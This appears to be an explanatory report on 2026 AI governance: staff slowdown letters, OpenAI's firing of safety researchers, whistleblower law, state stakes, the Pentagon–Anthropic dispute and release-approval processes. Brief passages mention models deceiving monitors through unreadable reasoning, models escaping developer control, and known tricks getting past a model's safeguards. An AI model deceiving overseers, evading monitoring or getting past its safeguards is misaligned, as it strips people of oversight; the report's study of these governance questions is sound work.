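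The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at launch, and the number later reached 1,386. OpenAI employees accounted for 394. The other companies' totals are not public, but the names of their senior signatories are.

| Company | Senior signatories | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Endorsed the letter |
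| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety | Gave CNN no immediate response |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research | Declined to comment to CNN |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist | Not reported |

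OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on pacing, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) and The Next Web.

Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the 1,386 signatories made up 8% to 10% of employees at the leading developers. By her estimate, most employees did not sign, though they may have had reasons other than disagreement. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who was unsure what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

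Unlike with the 2023 letter, nobody threatened to resign and no executive had to give up anything. It is hard to call the letter pressure from below, because Amodei signed it himself, along with three more of the seven founders who direct a majority of Anthropic's votes. The letter was useful because it made support for slowing down visible across companies, and a developer that expects its rivals to slow down too loses less by waiting.

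In November, Pachocki went further and proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits on model capability until they could better understand and monitor their models. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Altman supported the idea. Pachocki was among the first to resign over Altman's dismissal in 2023, so employees who defend management can also argue for slower development on safety grounds.

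### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the dismissals to a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site. The article claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a design that improved performance but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI suspected a leak.

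The three had been arguing against such designs. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text, known as a chain of thought, and researchers read it for signs that a model is deceiving them or planning something harmful. Balesni had helped write a proposal that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. OpenAI had also authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

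In September, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Each of them describes a different reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says that a manager told him he was losing his job over the way he communicated with METR, without details or anything in writing. He believes the real cause was his warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
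- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported within minutes.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say the article harmed their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access similar to an employee's, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set clear rules for working with outsiders. They wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

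OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models needs a commitment from the whole industry. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves the case against Wang unclear.

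Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting model designs, and even Anthropic doesn't let its staff share them with METR. OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' public criticism for months, so that criticism doesn't prove the firings were retaliation. But OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and the researchers say they had no chance to answer some of the allegations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers and that OpenAI's staff kept silent. The staff may have been afraid, agreed with the company or not wanted to discuss colleagues' employment.

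In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In a letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Constantin reports that they also asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. No answer, lawsuit or reinstatement had become public by the end of November.

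The researchers got part of their first request. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, depending on the task. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the three former employees consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

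If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But a nervous employee still could not have such a conversation without OpenAI finding out.

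### What the law protects

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from these agreements and said it would not cancel any shares already earned. The following month, 13 current and former employees of leading developers, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, The Hill reported.

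OpenAI's change lets people criticise the company after they leave, but not reveal confidential information. It also does not protect the jobs of people who speak out while still employed. Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid.

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's AI safety law, has protected employees from dismissal for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that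 it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

The EU AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, which has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders who learn of a breach through work |
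| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the Act |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or public authorities; the press if those fail to act or the danger is imminent |
| Main gaps | Contractors, most other staff, and disclosures to journalists or outside researchers | Dangerous but lawful conduct, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market |

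Other laws fill some of these gaps. California protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or regulatory breach to the government, and federal law protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud. The federal law would now protect an Anthropic engineer who reported that the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but not one who reported only that a model was dangerous.

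Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. Their warnings to managers could be protected if the researchers reasonably believed that unreadable reasoning created a catastrophic danger. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would not be, because neither is a public authority or a colleague. OpenAI could also defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. The law therefore protects a researcher who warns the attorney general much better than one who discusses the concern with an outside expert, although researchers often need an expert's help to judge whether there is a danger.

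### When staff choose safety and when they choose growth

OpenAI's staff sided with growth in 2023. The company's survival, a share sale and a leader they trusted were all at stake, and the board had not told them what they would gain by giving these up. A guardian that dismissed a popular chief executive today could expect the same reaction, perhaps a stronger one with a stock market listing near. It would have a better chance of making the dismissal last if it could show employees the evidence behind it and had a successor they respected.

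Employees are more willing to support safety when it requires little sacrifice or when rivals make the same sacrifice. Agreed limits on all developers would slow every company at once, and Pacing the Frontier asked only for the tools to make such limits possible. Supporting a single delay also requires little sacrifice from staff, especially if they have seen the fault themselves. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it, and nobody reported threats to resign over the decision.

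Turnover can also shift the balance among employees. Researchers who care most about safety are the most likely to resign over it, and some who stay and object may lose their jobs. If a developer replaces them with people who joined for the product or the shares, fewer employees will defend later safety decisions, even if none of those who remain have changed their minds.

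## Governments as owners, customers and gatekeepers

A government can own shares in an AI developer, buy its services, or decide whether it may legally operate. As a shareholder, it can vote and may appoint directors, but it rarely has enough votes to decide on a release alone. As a customer, it can reject a model or demand different terms, though the developer can still sell to others. As a regulator, it can forbid a release if the law gives it that power.

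### Chinese golden shares and state funds

A golden share is a small stake, usually held by a state, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The best-known case at an AI developer is ByteDance, which develops the Doubao chatbot. In April 2021, a joint company of three Chinese state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary. One of the three was a fund that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had helped set up.

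The stake carries 1% of the subsidiary's votes and the right to appoint one of its three directors. According to the Financial Times, this director has a say in business strategy, mergers and the choice of senior executives, and can appoint the person responsible for policing content. The other two directors could outvote him on most matters, but they have good reason to listen to him because the CAC also regulates their products. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news apps, so it is unclear whether his rights extend to new versions of Doubao. In 2023 the same fund also took 1% of one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries and appointed a director, but a different part of Alibaba builds the Qwen models.

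Local governments have also invested in AI developers through ordinary funds. In 2025, funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their shares carry ordinary votes. Hong Kong's rules generally end early investors' special rights when a company lists, so these funds formally have less power over Zhipu than the state has over ByteDance's subsidiary through its 1% stake.

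### Gulf and French state investors

MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has backed Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023.

| State investor | Developer | Votes | Board seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
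| Three Chinese state bodies | ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary | 1% | One of three |
| China Internet Investment Fund | An Alibaba media subsidiary | 1% | One |
| Chinese local government funds | Zhipu | Ordinary votes | None known |
| MGX | OpenAI | Can help remove directors but not appoint them | None known |
| MGX and QIA | Anthropic | Part of the 49.9% for Class A holders, unless they hold non-voting Class N shares | None known |
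| MGX and QIA | SpaceX, through xAI | One per Class A share | None known |
| Bpifrance | Mistral | Minority shareholder; terms unpublished | None known |

None of the Gulf funds could use its stake to stop a release, because the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and trust, and Elon Musk control the companies' boards. The funds matter more as a source of future money. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment without giving up control, but admitted that the hope of further investment could give the funds some influence. Anthropic's stock market listing has since reduced its need for their money. OpenAI may depend more on MGX, because MGX also helps finance its Stargate data centre programme.

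France has more power over Mistral through law than through Bpifrance's shares. The French government can block foreign takeovers of companies working on critical technologies, including AI. It could use this power to keep Mistral French, but the power doesn't cover model launches.

### Proposals for a US federal stake

In June 2026, US politicians proposed several ways for the federal government to own part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious proposal, a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares. Sanders also wanted the government to have board seats and voting power so that the public could "stop what's bad" as well as share the profits, The Financial Express reported. Two law professors had proposed a similar tax that would not give the government control.

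OpenAI preferred to donate equity to the government, under a plan that SiliconANGLE (2026) described. In April, OpenAI had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to American households. President Trump said he had discussed partnerships with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Anthropic said it was not taking part in any talks about giving the government equity.

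The effect of a 50% stake would depend on each company's existing share structure. Suppose each developer had to give the government as many new shares as it already had, with one vote each:

- At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 60.8% to about 42%, so he would lose his majority.
- At OpenAI, the Foundation's stake would fall to about 11%, but it would still appoint every director. The government would have 50% of the votes, and would need two-thirds to remove one.
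- At Anthropic, the founders would keep their 50.1% of general votes, however many new shares the company issued.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the board seats Sanders proposes would therefore matter more than the shares, and Congress would have to override the companies' charters to create those seats.

Federal stakes give the government varying degrees of control. When the government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had taken a golden share in US Steel, which lets the president block plant closures and a move of the company's headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releases, but none of the June proposals included one.

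David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that the idea appealed even to conservatives (Ma, 2026). Fortune (2026) objected that buying into companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout. This objection is weaker for Anthropic, which has since raised more than $100 billion from investors.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned of a more serious safety problem. According to The Next Web, she said a government with shares in AI developers would be less willing to enforce safety rules that might reduce the value of those shares. The earlier release example shows how this could happen. A three-month delay costs the company a net $1.8 billion and spares outsiders $2.4 billion of expected harm. Suppose a government gives the avoided harm a weight of 0.8, or $1.92 billion, and the company's loss a weight of 0.5,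 or $0.9 billion. The delay is then worth about $1 billion to the government. If owning shares leads it to count the company's loss in full, the delay is worth only $0.12 billion, and the government would oppose it if the loss were slightly larger.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Governments also influence developers by buying from them. In 2026, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, tried to make Anthropic drop restrictions on its models.

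US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

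In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors would face the same demand.

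Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were contradictory, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

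Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. That morning, the under secretary who had written the case against it emailed Amodei new contract language, adding that "we are very close here".

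The department could have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years by cancelling its own agreement. The government also threatened to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors, which put several billion dollars of the company's 2026 revenue at risk, according to evidence Anthropic submitted in court. A government can therefore do far more damage than an ordinary customer, because it can also tell other customers whom to buy from.

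### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily suspended the measures on 26 March, and the government appealed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to interfere with how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

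Lin ruled on the whole California case on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law on sabotage by adversaries. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Lin also cited the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its new model, Mythos, as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

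On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the relevant law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a model would refuse work the department considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

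The rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage by an adversary | Section 4713, on supply-chain risks in federal purchasing |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Practical effect | Other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated work | The department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

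On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Its main argument was that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

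If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer may lose defence work for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. This gives companies that want such work a reason to release models to the military with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A smaller developer with one large government contract might have given in.

### China's approval before launch

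China's government has the strongest formal power over releases. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. The process usually works as follows:

1. The company tests its model and training data against official standards.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and user agreement.
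3. The office tries out the service through a test account and may ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it accepts the filing, the service receives a number and can launch.

A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, set out the tests. The company must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

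The 31 risks include discrimination, invasion of privacy, theft of trade secrets, and content that undermines state power or harms the country's image. They do not include a model escaping its developer's control. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might pass, even though a harmless one would fail if it discussed the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

The rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research or offers only abroad. The CAC had accepted more than 300 filings by the end of 2024, so the process does not stop most companies from launching. Its main effect is probably on how they train their models beforehand.

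### What the European Commission can do

The EU does not approve general-purpose models before release. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to document these models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

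Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

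The fine alone might not change a release decision. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. In the release example, the delay costs the company $2.4 billion and saves it $0.6 billion in expected losses. Even if an immediate release made the maximum fine certain, waiting would save only $2.1 billion, so the company would still release immediately. Losing the EU market for a year could cost a large developer much more than the fine, so the power to withdraw a model from that market is the stronger threat.

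Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice under which they send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks at about the time of its launch. The AI Act does not make them wait for the Office to read the report and agree. The Commission is therefore more likely to act after a model is in use, when a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not have ruled on the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed.

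### Testing by the US and UK institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that test models before release when developers let them, but neither can stop a launch. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models.

That autumn, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US testers found that publicly known tricks could get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, about four weeks before the institutes published their findings, so readers could not use the findings to object before the release.

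Testing can still improve a product. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI program that carries out tasks online. An attacker who combined them with another known weakness could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies don't need to be legally forced to make fixes this quick, but when a fix would require months of delay, the testers can only explain the danger to the company. The company may then find it harder to argue in court that it did not know.

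In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, as The Next Web reported. Submission remained voluntary, so a company unhappy with one report can refuse to share its next model, which gives testers a reason to be tactful.

| Government body | When it acts | Can it stop a release? |
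| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Before launch to the Chinese public | Yes, in mainland China |
| European Commission | Mostly after launch in the EU | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but does not approve launches |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Before launch, if the developer agrees | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Before launch, if the developer agrees | No |

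### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, including hacking into other systems, during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent directors should then read the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

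The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not require the auditor's approval for a release. The board committee could press for a delay, but at Meta and SpaceX its members would need the founder's votes to keep their seats.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the accord is weaker than what the companies had been asking for, and that they already did everything in it. It also quotes the accord's statement that these measures may later "make sense to codify into laws and regulations", which would suit the companies that had helped to write them. The claim that the companies already did everything goes too far, because although developers had hired outside testers before, an auditor who checks a company's whole monitoring system would see more than one who tests a finished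 model.

The accord at first had no deadlines. The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they aimed to have the board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the government still has no penalty for breaking them.

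The administration may rely on older laws instead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI. It was due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Both could make a careless release more expensive, but neither requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

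### Whose interests governments serve

The best argument for giving governments power over releases is that governments are responsible for people who cannot bargain with the developer. In a democracy, voters can also remove a government that neglects them. Hegseth used a version of this argument against Anthropic when he wrote that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives".

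He had a point about military operations, because a company that could approve or reject individual missions would have a power that nobody elected it to hold. But Anthropic's two limits were general contract terms, published in advance, and the department could have bought from someone else. One limit protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. On surveillance, the department was asking for more power over the public, so it could hardly claim to be the public's only representative.

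Governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the draft EU AI Act replace binding rules for the most general AI models with codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied for lighter rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising it. The French government could reasonably believe that its citizens would benefit from a strong French developer. But the proposal would have weakened protection for people in every EU country, most of whom had no stake in Mistral's success.

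China's filing system serves both the public and the ruling party. Its tests cover discrimination and invasions of privacy as well as criticism of the state, and a developer cannot accept only some of them. Governments elsewhere may also want to control what developers say. Lin found that the US government had acted against Anthropic largely because of the company's public criticism, which included arguments about AI safety.

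Parts of the same government often disagree. While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic as a risk, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use Mythos. The effect of state power therefore depends on which officials hold it. It also depends on whether anyone independent can review their decisions. Anthropic was able to take the government to court and won part of its case, whereas a Chinese developer that fails its security assessment is unlikely to persuade a judge to overrule the CAC.

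## How releases were approved, delayed or stopped in practice

At OpenAI the chief executive formally decides whether to release a model, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares the decision with one other executive. Safety staff advise these executives, and directors can overrule them. During 2026 both companies restricted models or paused training several times, but they seldom disclosed who had decided to do so.

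### OpenAI's approval steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most severe risks from biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of risk. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

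A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI employees, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
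4. The SAG recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster", so disagreement among its members does not hold back a release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more power than the framework suggests, because it can halt a release under OpenAI's agreement with California.

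OpenAI's framework does not name the SAG's members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (April 2025) reported that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. By August 2026 she had left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The post of chair is supposed to rotate, so someone else may have taken over before she left.

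The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken OpenAI's safeguards, but its standards still depend partly on its least careful competitor.

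OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law. The framework refers readers to the same steps for release decisions. It says the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes, but does not mention a power to veto a launch in Europe.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive decides on releases together with its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. They share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can overrule them, but the trust cannot.

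Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Having both him and Dario Amodei approve a release is safer than having one person do it, but they have worked together for years and both own large stakes in the company. They also both vote in Founder LLC, so the two approvals come from the same controlling group.

Google DeepMind is less clear about who sits on the internal governance body that approves its safeguards. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three councils as examples, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but did not specify which would make the final decision on a particular model.

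| Developer | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designee | SSC and the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Safety staff; Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | An internal governance body | Alphabet's chief executive and board |

Independent reviewers have found companies' safety frameworks too vague to predict what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the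 shortfall with methods already in use.

The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance. Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. That criticism fits Google DeepMind better than OpenAI, whose framework clearly gives the decision to the chief executive. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document could score poorly. They also predate Anthropic's largest change to its framework.

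### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

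Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could become less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the paused developer would be less able to do safety research on the newest models. Kaplan told Time magazine that making commitments alone made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead.

This reasoning resembles the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But the leading developers are close together, so the condition for a pause will rarely be met. If each developer will stop only when it has a large lead, none will stop, even if they all think the danger is serious.

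Chris Painter of the research organisation METR read a draft of Anthropic's policy and liked its emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic chose a weaker promise that it was more likely to keep. Under a fixed threshold, if nobody yet knows how to build the required safeguards, the company must either stop for an unknown period or break its promise.

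After the change made pauses optional, Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer and postponed pre-training in November. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when the next pause will come, and a new chief executive could decide against one without breaking the policy.

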